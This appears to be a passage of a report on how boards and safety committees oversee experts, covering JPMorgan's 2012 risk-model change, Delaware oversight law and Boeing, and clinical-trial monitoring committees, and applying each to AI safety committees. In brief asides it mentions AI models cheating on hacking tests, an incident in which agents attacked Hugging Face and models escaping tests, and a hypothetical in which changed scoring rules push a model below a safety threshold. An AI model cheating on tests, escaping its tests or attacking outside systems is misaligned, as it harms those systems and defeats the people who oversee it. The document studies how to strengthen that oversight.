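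Without a rule on cybersecurity expertise, companies decide what to disclose about it. A third of the 25 largest companies highlighted cybersecurity expertise in a director's biography, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC declines to require identification of cybersecurity expertise on board*. In a 2023 survey for Deloitte's *Audit committee practices report*, 93% of respondents said their audit committee had finance or accounting expertise, while some of those dissatisfied with their committee's skills named cybersecurity and technology as gaps. These figures measure different things, but they are what we would expect if boards mostly recruit the expertise they have to report.

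### Accounting has a rulebook

Audit committees have an advantage over AI safety committees because accountants largely agree on what correct accounts look like. Two accountants may disagree about how many customers will fail to pay, but they start from the same written principles, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow them. AI evaluators have no equivalent principles, even for a question as basic as how to count runs in which a model cheated.

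Accounting is also a licensed profession, so a board with no accountants can check whether a candidate passed the exams and whether a regulator has disciplined them. A board looking for an expert on AI evaluations has to rely on publications, former employers and reputation, which are harder for lay directors to interpret. Accounting errors also tend to come out eventually, whereas a safety committee's mistakes may never be discovered. When a company has to correct its published accounts, investors get some evidence about its audit committee.

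Even the word "expert" is harder to define for AI. Chris Liddell, the former finance chief on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, is a lay member there but would very probably qualify as a financial expert on an audit committee. If AI developers copied the SEC's final definition, an executive who had supervised machine learning researchers might count as an expert without being able to tell whether a test was too weak. Evidence from share prices supports a narrower definition, based on having run or checked evaluations, but most people with that experience have ties to an AI developer. The SEC faced the same difficulty. A strict rule might have forced insurance and oil companies to recruit from their competitors, so it did not require experience in the same industry. That works for accounting because its principles are much the same across industries. Knowing how to test a drug or a bank's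 computers is a less reliable guide to testing an AI model.

The SEC expects one person, the audit committee's financial expert, to have every relevant skill. That is unrealistic for a safety committee, whose evidence ranges from biology to hacking. An AI developer could instead disclose which kinds of evidence each member can assess unaided and which kinds no member can.

The committee's control over its advisers and auditor is much easier to copy, because it doesn't depend on settled standards. An AI developer could let its safety committee choose the outside assessor, set the fee and receive the full report before management does. The developer could also make some of the disclosures that opponents of the cybersecurity rule suggested as alternatives, such as which outside experts the board relies on and how often directors meet the head of security. An investor or regulator could then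 see whether the lay members can consult anyone besides management.

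## JPMorgan's risk committee and the 2012 trading loss

A bank can change how it calculates its own risk at almost any time. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, did so in January 2012, when one of its units was breaking its risk limits. The new mathematical model halved the unit's reported risk, while the unit's traders went on to triple their position. The bank lost about $6.2 billion. The three directors on the board's risk committee were supposed to oversee the bank's handling of risk, but probably none of them could have examined the model without help.

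Most of the published figures come from two investigations. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March 2013, and a task force of the bank's managers had reported two months earlier. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the task force's report an inside job because the managers wrote that their views of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, were consistent with the conclusions he had already reached about himself. That is a good reason to distrust how the report allocates blame, but its account of the faulty model is more believable because it embarrassed the bank.

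### What value at risk measures

Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a fairly bad day. Suppose a bank applies the price changes from each of the last 100 trading days to its current portfolio. It finds that the portfolio would have lost more than $50 million on five of those days, and gained money or lost less than that on the other 95. The portfolio's one-day value at risk, at the 95% level, is then $50 million. The bank should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20, or roughly once a month.

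Boards like value at risk because it puts many kinds of investment on one scale, but it doesn't show how bad the worst days are. If the five worst losses were $52 million, $55 million, $60 million, $64 million and $70 million, the value at risk would be $50 million, and it would stay the same if the largest loss were $900 million instead.

The result also depends on the model's estimate of how much prices will move. Suppose a $10 billion portfolio typically moves by 0.5%, or $50 million, a day. Under the common assumption that daily changes follow a bell curve, its value at risk is about 1.645 times that, or $82 million. If a new model lowers the estimate of typical movement to 0.25%, the value at risk falls to $41 million, though the bank's holdings haven't changed. Under a $60 million limit, traders who were over the limit would now have room to buy over 40% more.

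### How the reported risk fell by half

The unit was the Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Part of its job was to reduce the bank's risks. It held credit derivatives, which work rather like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts and change in value as lenders grow more or less worried. According to the Senate investigators, these contracts covered a net $51 billion of debt at the end of 2011 and $157 billion three months later. Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses* reports that the trades became so large that the bank couldn't easily get out of them. Bruno Iksil placed many of the trades, and other traders nicknamed him the London Whale.

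In mid-January the unit went over its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised both limits. Dimon approved the bank-wide increase by email, after being told in the request that a new model for the unit was nearly ready and would lower its value-at-risk.

The bank began using the new model at the end of January. On the first day's data, it estimated the unit's value at risk at $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model. The change moved the unit from $37 million over its normal limit to $29 million under it.

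The unit's staff had reasonable grounds for wanting a new model, since they believed the old one overstated their risk and international rules on bank capital were changing. But the task force found that the new model ran on Excel spreadsheets, with staff copying and pasting data by hand from one to the next. The bank's model reviewers had noticed operational problems and approved it anyway. The task force thought pressure from the unit may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

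The task force also reported a formula error in the spreadsheet, which divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved every measured change. For example, a rise from 100 to 110 would be measured as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The error may not account for the whole fall in the unit's figure, since the model was meant to produce a lower number even when it worked properly.

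The bank went back to the old model in May and published a corrected average for the first quarter:

| Value at risk of the Chief Investment Office | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million |
| Average, January to March 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

The bank had other warnings besides value at risk. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and advisory levels between January and April. In late February, another of the bank's models estimated that the credit portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year in very bad conditions. A senior risk manager in the unit wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The estimate was for an extreme case and not a forecast, so its closeness to the final loss is partly luck. Still, he dismissed this measure, which had risen sharply, at about the time the bank accepted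 another that had fallen.

### What reached the directors

The press reported the unit's enormous trades on 6 April, and a week later Dimon called the matter "a complete tempest in a teapot". On 10 May the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion. By then a non-expert could have seen that something had gone badly wrong, but the unit had built most of the position by the end of March.

Financial Advisor reports that, in the board's view, the dangers "weren't elevated". The bank's managers had already conceded much the same in JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), which described the unit's first-quarter judgement, execution and escalation (passing problems up to someone with the authority to deal with them) as poor.

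The committee did receive information about the unit. American Banker's *JPM Battles More Calls to Overhaul Board, Name New Chairman* quotes the board's own review, which found that directors had been given "non-contextualized data" instead of something distilled into a useful form. For example, a director who saw only the value at risk of $66 million and the $95 million limit would reasonably have concluded that the unit's risk was acceptable. The director needed the figure from the old model to learn otherwise.

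The review committee's recommendations suggest what had been missing. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) lists clearer presentations on the main risks of each business, "more systematic reporting" on model approvals and serious limit breaches, and a requirement that the risk committee agree before management hires or dismisses the chief risk officer. The review committee had its own lawyers and an expert adviser, but such an adviser would have been more useful to the risk committee in January 2012.

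The SEC found in 2013 that senior management had not adequately informed the audit committee of problems with how the unit valued its trades, although management knew of them by early May 2012. Management therefore left both board committees that might have asked questions without enough information.

### The committee's members

Treasury & Risk's *JPMorgan Board Lacks Risk Savvy* (2012) unkindly describes the risk committee's three members as a museum head, a billionaire's grandson and the chief executive of a company that makes flight controls and work boots. They were Ellen Futter of the American Museum of Natural History, James Crown, who ran his family's investment firm and chaired the committee, and David Cote of Honeywell. The committee met seven times in 2011, and its membership had not changed since 2008. Fortune's *JPMorgan's board is unchanged after $6 billion trading loss* (2013)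 adds that the committee was smaller than any of its rivals' risk committees. Goldman Sachs's had eight members.

Before the loss, CtW Investment Group, a shareholder group backed by labour unions, wrote to the bank on 1 April 2011 that a committee of three "without a single expert in banking or financial regulation" was not up to the task, according to The Fiscal Times' *JPMorgan was warned risk management not up to task* (2012). The group wanted Futter removed because she had been a director of the insurer AIG before its near-collapse in 2008.

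The members had more financial experience than these descriptions suggest. Crown had been a vice president at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and Futter had chaired the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the early 1990s, as elEconomista notes. But Crown had left Wall Street more than 25 years earlier, before banks made much use of value at risk or credit derivatives, and directors of regional Federal Reserve banks don't examine commercial banks. All three members were laypeople on credit derivatives models, though their biographies could easily suggest otherwise.

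In May 2013 CtW Investment Group's *Please Vote AGAINST the Re-election of Directors Crown, Futter, Cote and Jackson* (2013) asked shareholders to remove the three members of the risk committee and the chair of the audit committee. A further letter, *Please Consider the Conflicts of Interests and Other Concerns* (2013), argued that the four had extensive potential conflicts of interest, a complaint about their independence rather than their expertise. The three risk committee members were re-elected with 53% to 59% of the vote, whereas directors usually get well over 90%. Futter and Cote left the board that summer. CtW Investment Group's *JPMorgan Directors’ Departures a Good Start but More Reforms Needed* (2013) called on the board to overhaul how it managed risk.

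### Would an expert have caught it?

Most of the people who did know about the new model were experts. Dimon had spent his career in finance, the bank's chief risk officer knew that the unit had broken its limit, and the model reviewers specialized in this kind of calculation. None of them stopped the change. The task force said Dimon could have better tested his reliance on what he was told.

The regulators did no better. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised the bank, received routine reports that mentioned both the breached limit and the coming model, but Senate investigators found that it did not follow up at the time. The bank also left the unit's results out of some of the reports it sent the regulator, so the examiners had incomplete information. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) drew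 lessons from the Federal Reserve's supervision of the unit.

Expertise on the committee might still have helped. The unit's risk managers worked alongside the traders they were checking, and the board's review later recommended that the board make clear to management how capable, senior and independent it expected such staff to be. A retired risk manager on the committee would have been independent of the unit. She would probably have known that a bank can lower its value at risk by changing the model, and have asked to hear about every change. She might also have wanted a second measure, because value at risk reveals little about losses on the worst days.

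But she could have asked about the unit only if the committee had a reason to discuss it. The committee met seven times a year and had a whole bank to oversee, so it might have spent January on mortgages. If management had told her about the model, she would have learned that specialists had approved it, and she probably wouldn't have opened the spreadsheets herself. So probably no director could have caught the arithmetic error. The halved figure would have been easier to catch, if someone had shown it to the committee.

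So an expert would have improved the committee's chances mainly by demanding better reports. This claim is more modest than CtW's, and it doesn't support filling the committee with bankers. Bankers' shared habits may have hurt the local banks in the study of expert-heavy boards.

### The rule on bank risk committees

American law now requires large banks to have some of the expertise that JPMorgan's committee lacked. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, a risk committee must include at least one person with experience in identifying, assessing and managing the risks of "large, complex firms". Congress passed the Act in response to the financial crisis, but the Federal Reserve did not issue its final rule on this requirement until 2014.

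Read literally, the Act might have let JPMorgan name Cote, since Honeywell is large and complex. The Federal Reserve's rule is narrower for the biggest banks, requiring experience at large, complex *financial* firms. Someone who had managed risk at a mortgage lender could still meet this requirement without understanding credit derivatives. The rule also requires the committee's chair to be an independent director.

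JPMorgan moved before the rule took effect. In September 2013 it appointed Linda Bammann, who had been its deputy head of risk management until 2005. She had the skill that critics wanted. Choosing a former executive was a little awkward, though she had been away for eight years.

There is little evidence that the rule works. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banks on the strength of their risk management, based partly on whether an independent director on the risk committee had banking experience. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis took less extreme risk and did better during it. But the score also included other factors, such as the chief risk officer's pay and seniority, so it can't isolate the effect of one experienced director. Cautious banks may also choose both better controls and safer investments.

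The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is discouraging because the bank was large enough for the rule to apply. Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve (2023) found that the bank had changed its assumptions in ways that reduced its measured interest-rate risk without dealing with the risk itself, and that management had not given the board adequate information. A bank subject to the rule could therefore repeat two of JPMorgan's main mistakes, though one failure can't show how many others the rule prevented.

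### The question a lay member could have asked

A director did not need to understand the model to ask whether the method had changed since the last report and what the old method would show. In February 2012, a truthful answer would have been that the method had changed and that the old one showed about twice as much risk.

Management would have replied that the old model was too cautious, that the new one was better, and that the bank's reviewers had approved it. This might have been true, and lay members couldn't have judged whether it was. But they could have noticed that the new model arrived in the same month as the breach and ended it. They could then have asked for the figures from both models at every meeting for six months, and kept the old limit on the old model's figure until somebody outside the unit had explained the difference. They could also have asked for the size of the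 position, which doesn't depend on a model of how prices move and would have tripled by the end of March.

An AI safety committee can make the same request. Suppose a developer's policy requires further safeguards once a model succeeds in 20% of attempts at a hacking exercise. The last model scored 18%. The new one scores 12%, but the testers have cut the time allowed for each attempt and stopped counting runs in which the model cheated. Under the old rules it scores 26%. The new rules may be sensible, and experts disagree about how to count such runs, as they did over the model with three time horizons. The committee still needs to know that the new model is below the threshold only because the rules changed.

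If every new model gets full marks on last year's exercise, repeating it won't show which model is more dangerous. The testers can then run the new exercise on last year's model, which gives the committee at least one pair of scores on the same scale. A standing rule would be better than relying on a director to remember to ask for the comparison. Whenever management changed a test, a scoring rule or a threshold, it would have to report the result under both the old and new versions in the briefing and name the person who approved the change.

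## Boeing's board and the law on relying on experts

A director who approves a report without being able to check it has usually not broken the law. Under American company law, directors are expected to rely on other people, and those who do so honestly face few further requirements. Delaware's law matters most here because Boeing, Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are all Delaware corporations. Delaware courts have applied that law to Boeing's directors, who oversaw an aircraft model that crashed twice within five months.

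### The duty to find out

In the 1990s Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement in 1996 and said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law.

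Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

The best-known case on the first part is Marchand v. Barnhill, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, set aside no regular time for it and did not require management to report on it. The court let the claim proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell and that the directors therefore had to make some effort to stay informed about it.

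These suits seldom succeed. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), Jones Day's commentary on Marchand, repeats an old description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". One reason is that a company's charter can spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, as the State of Delaware explains. Courts treat a failure of oversight as disloyalty, so stockholders must show bad faith. A director who tried to oversee safety but did it badly will probably win.

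### When directors can rely on others

Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on what its officers, employees and board committees tell them (quoted in Uebler, 2020). They can also rely on an outsider if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the question is within the person's expertise.

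On a plain reading, the conditions about expertise and careful selection apply only to outsiders. A safety committee that relies on the company's head of testing only has to act in good faith, while one that hires its own adviser must also choose that adviser carefully. This is odd for a committee whose job is to check management, though a court would be unlikely to protect directors who knew that the head of testing lacked the necessary expertise.

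*Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) calls good faith both the most important condition and the trickiest. The Delaware Supreme Court partly explained what good faith requires in Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not read the agreement. The court said the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that the talk did not qualify as a report the directors could rely on.

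In Brehm v. Eisner, a case from 2000 about a Disney executive's severance pay, the same court listed the ways a stockholder can defeat the defence:

- The directors did not actually rely on the expert.
- They did not rely in good faith.
- They could not reasonably have believed that the question was within the expert's competence.
- They were to blame for a careless choice of expert.
- They overlooked something so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said.
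- The decision was so bad that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The fifth item matters most for lay members, because an expert's approval doesn't excuse them for missing what anyone would notice. But the standard is gross negligence, and the time limit testers set on each attempt is not obvious to someone who has never run a break-in exercise.

Honest reliance on experts may not fully protect directors. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned that a recent ruling on the sale of the ambulance company Rural/Metro had exposed gaps in the protection for conscientious directors, who care about their reputations as well as their money.

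### Boeing's directors and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had flight control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on a single sensor, and false readings contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

Stockholders, including New York's state pension fund, sued Boeing's officers and directors. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead. She based her reasoning on the two parts of the oversight duty.

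On the first part, the plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The full board didn't discuss safety regularly, and no rule required management to bring safety problems to the directors. Management chose when to report to the board and wrote mostly about production and sales. The court held that such reports were no substitute for a system that the board itself had set up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also regulated Boeing, but directors cannot leave their own job to a regulator.

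On the second part, the court treated the Lion Air crash as a warning that the directors had ignored. They mostly accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and put off their own investigation. The second crash happened less than five months after the first. The court inferred bad faith partly because directors had publicly claimed to have done more about safety than the company's records supported.

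The judge had to assume that the complaint's factual claims were true, and no trial ever tested them. Still, all of her criticisms would apply to a board of aeronautical engineers who understood the flight software but behaved in the same way. After the first crash, a lay director could have asked what the software would do if one sensor failed, and people at Boeing knew the answer.

### The settlement

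The two sides settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and the court approved the deal in February 2022. The directors' insurers paid the full amount, according to ISS's *Investors await Boeing 737 MAX settlement*. The money went to Boeing because the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf, so the victims' families had to bring their own claims.

Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by lawyers for the stockholders, lists the changes Boeing accepted. Boeing had to elect another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. Carrier Management reports that it had a year to do so. At least three directors had to have "knowledge, experience and/or expertise" in one of these fields. The chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer had to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee.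 An ombudsperson would take safety concerns from employees for five years.

The condition on expertise is loose. A director who had run an airline's finances for twenty years would have aviation experience, but might understand a dispute about sensors no better than a retired judge. The SEC's final definition of a financial expert has a similar weakness. The reporting condition is stricter, but both officers are part of management, and the ombudsperson reports to one of them.

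### Who sat on the safety committee

Boeing announced the Aerospace Safety Committee in September 2019, well before the settlement. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing Names New Safety Panel* (2019), its job was to oversee safety in the design, development, manufacture and delivery of the company's products. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing board establishes permanent aerospace safety committee* names the first three members. Edmund Giambastiani, the chair, was a retired admiral who had trained on nuclear submarines. Lynn Good ran Duke Energy, an electricity company, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. All three knew industries where mistakes can kill people, but none was known for designing or building aircraft. All three were already on the board before the crashes.

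By March 2023 the committee had much more relevant experience. A Boeing document for that year's stockholder meeting lists five members:

- David Joyce had run GE Aviation, which makes jet engines.
- David Gitlin ran Carrier, which makes air conditioning, and had worked in aerospace for more than 20 years.
- Stayce Harris had been a United Airlines pilot and the US Air Force's inspector general.
- John Richardson had headed the US Navy and, before that, its nuclear propulsion programme.
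- Kellner remained from the original committee.

Few board committees could be better suited to their subject. Joyce and Gitlin knew how aerospace companies make things, Harris knew what a pilot needs from an aircraft, and Richardson had overseen reactors where a small error could be disastrous. They probably wouldn't have been satisfied with the assurances that Boeing's board accepted in 2018.

### The door plug

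On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space where some airlines have an extra exit. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that nearby rivets could be repaired, but nobody recorded the removal, so nothing prompted an inspector to check that the bolts were back.

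No director could have learned about those bolts from committee papers. If the factory floor produces no record, managers have nothing to pass up, and even an expert engineer would see a clean report. The broader problem was easier to find. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in 2025 that Boeing's procedure for recording removed parts had caused trouble for years and that attempts to fix it had failed. A committee member who knew factories might have asked how often auditors compared finished aircraft with their paperwork, and how many mismatches they found. The committee's papers are private, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked or whether the answer was accurate.

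The committee responded quickly after the accident. According to Boeing's *2024 Investor Update* (2024), the committee met the next day and held five meetings in 45 days. Its chair visited the factory, and the company hired Kirkland Donald, a retired admiral, to review its quality controls and make recommendations to the committee and the chief executive. This was far better than the old board's response to Lion Air. One drawback was that Donald had also run the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, just before Richardson, so he may have shared some of Richardson's assumptions.

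### What employees were not passing on

Seven weeks after the door plug failure, a panel of experts gave the FAA a report on Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review after the MAX crashes, and the panel started work in 2023, before the accident. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees over safety. Staff found the company's safety procedures complicated and confusing. Some employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf could still suffer for raising a problem, because managers influenced their pay and their chances of being laid off.

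Reports to Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel, suggest how much the directors might have been missing. Employees made more than six times as many reports in early 2024 as in the same period of 2023, according to an account of Boeing's safety work from Atlas Network. Boeing had held special sessions on quality and urged people to come forward, so some of the new reports may have been trivial, and the increase doesn't prove that the factory had become more dangerous. But employees probably had most of these concerns before 2024, and many had apparently kept quiet or told only their supervisors.

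So Boeing added expert members faster than it fixed the way bad news reached them. The experts may still have prevented accidents without anyone knowing, and one missing record is not a fair test of a committee that oversees such a large company. But they could only assess the information they received, and employees who fear for their pay will withhold the same facts from a committee of engineers as from a committee of lawyers.

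The committee's current rules address some of this. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires every meeting to cover significant safety events since the last one. The chief engineer, the ombudsperson and others can speak to the committee in private, and the committee advises on choosing and removing the ombudsperson. It reviews how the company handles Speak Up reports twice a year and can hire outside experts at Boeing's expense. But the charter only requires briefings to be sufficient for members "to understand management’s judgment". Members who want to challenge that judgement also need the evidence against it and the names of the engineers who disagreed.

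The charter still requires relevant expertise only "to the extent possible", as the 2021 version did. In December 2025, Boeing added Bradley Tilden, former chief executive of Alaska Air Group, the parent of the airline whose aircraft lost its door plug (Boeing, 2025). He knows what airlines need from Boeing, but he rose through finance, not engineering. Reporting habits will take longer to change than the membership. After the accident, the chief aerospace safety officer wrote in Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) that the company still had work to do to make every employee understand the link between quality and safety.

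### How the law applies to AI developers

Model safety is very plausibly "mission critical" for a company whose main product is AI models, as food safety was for Blue Bell. A developer whose board had no safety committee, no regular discussion of safety and no required reports would be in much the same position as Boeing in 2018. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised a committee that hears from managers and auditors, which should be enough to meet the first part of the duty.

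Directors are harder to hold liable for failing to oversee a danger that breaks no law. Hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used its product to reach its customers, in an attack discovered in December 2020. Stockholders sued, complaining that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, noting that the company had not broken a law and that board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, even if they handled it poorly. A stockholder suing over a dangerous but lawful AI release would also face the objection that no law was broken. The objection is weaker in California, which can fine a developer for violating its own published safety framework, because directors overseeing that framework are overseeing legal compliance as well as business risk.

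The second part of the duty applies once directors have been warned of a problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's directors could hardly claim not to know that models might escape a test. If they had accepted management's word that the problem was fixed, instead of having the safety committee oversee an investigation, their response would have looked a lot like that of Boeing's board after the Lion Air crash.

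It is also unclear who would sue. OpenAI's committee belongs to a nonprofit foundation, which has no stockholders, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California are more likely to hold the committee's members to account. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has stockholders who could sue.

The table compares how the law would probably treat a safety committee's conduct with whether the committee did its job. The legal answers are based on the general rules above, and a court might disagree.

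| What happened | Are the directors legally safe? | Did oversight work? |
|---|---|---|
| Management reports 300 failed break-in attempts but not that testers cut each one short | Yes | No |
| Members approve a release after a short talk, with no papers and no questions | Doubtful, though the charter may spare them damages | No |
| A computer scientist assures members that a model can't help make a biological weapon, and they know this isn't his field | Doubtful | No |
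| An outside assessor warns that the tests are too weak, and members knowingly ignore it | No | No |
| Members delay a release for a better test, and the model later causes harm anyway | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone could expect |

The first row is the most worrying because the directors relied honestly on an officer whose job was to know, so they have no legal reason to behave differently next time. Getting a second opinion could even make their legal position slightly harder, since a director who reads a warning in it must then act on it. Deliberately avoiding such warnings would be worse, because a court could treat that as bad faith.

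The law rewards good records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) suggests that documenting oversight may be even more important for litigation than the reminder to carry it out. Stockholders can demand certain company records before they sue, and if the minutes never mention safety, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it. In 2025, Delaware limited most of these demands to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

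Minutes showing that management presented the safety case and the members discussed it could satisfy a committee's lawyers. The committee would learn more if the minutes also recorded which questions management couldn't answer, which requests management refused and who disagreed with management's conclusion. The members could start the next meeting with that list.

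## Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

A data monitoring committee is a group of outsiders who review a clinical trial's results while the trial is still running and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. Its members usually see the most important results before the company does, whereas Boeing's safety committee learns most of what it knows about the aircraft from management. Data monitoring committees date from the 1960s and are the most developed example of structured briefing. Their members receive reports in a fixed form and work from questions and thresholds agreed in advance.

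### Why the company can't look

Suppose 1,000 patients with a serious heart condition join a trial of a new drug. Half get the drug and half get a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. If the company learned halfway through that the drug was doing badly, it might be tempted to change the trial in the drug's favor. If the doctors learned that the drug was doing well, they might stop enrolling patients because some would get the placebo. Somebody still has to check the results during the trial, because the drug may be killing people.

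According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advisers to the National Institutes of Health proposed formal committees in 1967. They thought that people who had designed or were running a trial could not be fully objective about its early results. The FDA, which regulates medicines, wants only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports to see unblinded results, meaning results sorted by treatment.

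The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, usually appoints the committee's members and makes the final decision. The committee therefore has less formal power than OpenAI's, which can halt a release. But the FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation to it, so a sponsor that ignored one would probably have to explain why to the FDA, which can stop the trial.

### Members and charter

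Most committees consist of a biostatistician and clinicians who know the disease. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the plan for a trial of stopping antibiotics in patients with viral infections, describes a committee of two clinicians and a statistician. *Effects of midazolam on postoperative delirium in elderly patients undergoing spinal surgery* describes a committee of an anaesthetist, a biostatistician and an ethicist. For *PROCalcitonin-based algorithm for antibiotic use in Acute Pancreatitis (PROCAP)*, the researchers planned a committee with a chair, a statistician and a patient advocate.

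Data monitoring committees mostly avoid the problem of lay members by recruiting experts. The FDA's view is that even the ethicist should know how to design and interpret a trial. But no member is an expert on everything. A heart specialist knows what a stroke does to a patient but may still need the statistician to judge whether nine extra strokes could be due to chance.

A committee of three with one statistician also has the weakness OpenAI's committee had when it relied on Kolter alone. As a partial remedy, the FDA suggests that the committee's charter define a quorum that includes particular disciplines. An AI safety committee could adopt the same rule and refuse to decide on a biological evaluation unless someone who can assess it is present.

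A written charter sets out what questions the committee will answer, what data it will see and when, who can attend its meetings, and what it can recommend. The FDA wants every member to agree to the charter before anyone analyses the early results, and ideally before the first patient joins the trial.

Committee members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee. The FDA also advises against most candidates with strong known views on the treatment. A similar rule for AI might exclude Christiano, who has published his estimates of the chance of catastrophe, along with many others who have studied the danger closely. The FDA warns that defining independence too rigidly can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers.

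### Open and closed sessions

The committee's report usually has two parts. The open part covers matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data for all patients together. The sponsor's staff can attend the session on this part, answer questions and explain problems that an outsider might miss.

In the closed session, the members compare the treatment groups. The only other person present is an independent statistician, who prepares and presents the figures. This statistician has no vote, should not work for the sponsor, and takes no part in decisions about changing the trial. The figures therefore reach the committee without passing through the sponsor, and the committee's own statistician can question them.

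After a data monitoring committee meets, the sponsor may hear only that the committee "recommends that the trial continue as designed". The ATHENIAN trial's committee meets after 40, 100 and 200 patients have completed the trial. It tells the steering committee whether to continue but does not disclose the results.

An AI safety committee could easily copy the closed session, where lay members could admit, without management in the room, that they hadn't understood something. The independent statistician would be harder to copy. An internal auditor or outside assessor with access to the test logs could do a similar job by giving the committee the number of attempts, successes and discarded runs before management offered its interpretation. The FDA acknowledges the difficulty of having figures prepared by someone who is independent but also knows the study well, and the same difficulty would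 arise here.

### A stopping rule with numbers

Suppose the committee for the heart trial plans to look at the deaths five times, once after every 200 patients. At each look the statistician calculates *z*, the difference between the two groups' death rates divided by the typical difference that chance alone would produce. If the drug does nothing and the committee looks only once, at the end, *z* has a 5% chance of being above 1.96 or below −1.96.

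But five looks give chance five opportunities. If the committee stopped the first time *z* went beyond 1.96, a useless drug would appear to help or harm patients in about 14% of trials. A method that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979 brings this back to 5% by demanding much stronger evidence early on. For five equally spaced looks, the boundary at look *k* is

*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

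| Look | Patients so far | Boundary for *z*, in either direction | Chance of crossing it at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

The chances in the last column overlap because a trial that crosses one boundary is likely to cross the next as well. The overall chance of crossing at least one boundary is 5%.

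Suppose that at every look 20% of the placebo patients and 12% of those on the drug have died. At the first look that is 20 deaths against 12, and *z* is 1.54. At the second it is 40 against 24, and *z* is 2.18. The trial continues because the boundary at that look is 3.23, though someone who knew only the usual 1.96 would want to stop. At the third look, with 60 deaths against 36, *z* is 2.67 and crosses the boundary of 2.63. A difference this large is much less likely to arise by chance with 600 patients than with the smaller numbers at the earlier looks.

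### What a lay member can check

A patient advocate who cannot calculate *z* can see that 2.67 is more than 2.63. They can also check that this is the third planned look, that it includes 600 patients and that deaths are the outcome named in the charter. They still depend on the experts to judge whether the statistician handled missing patients properly.

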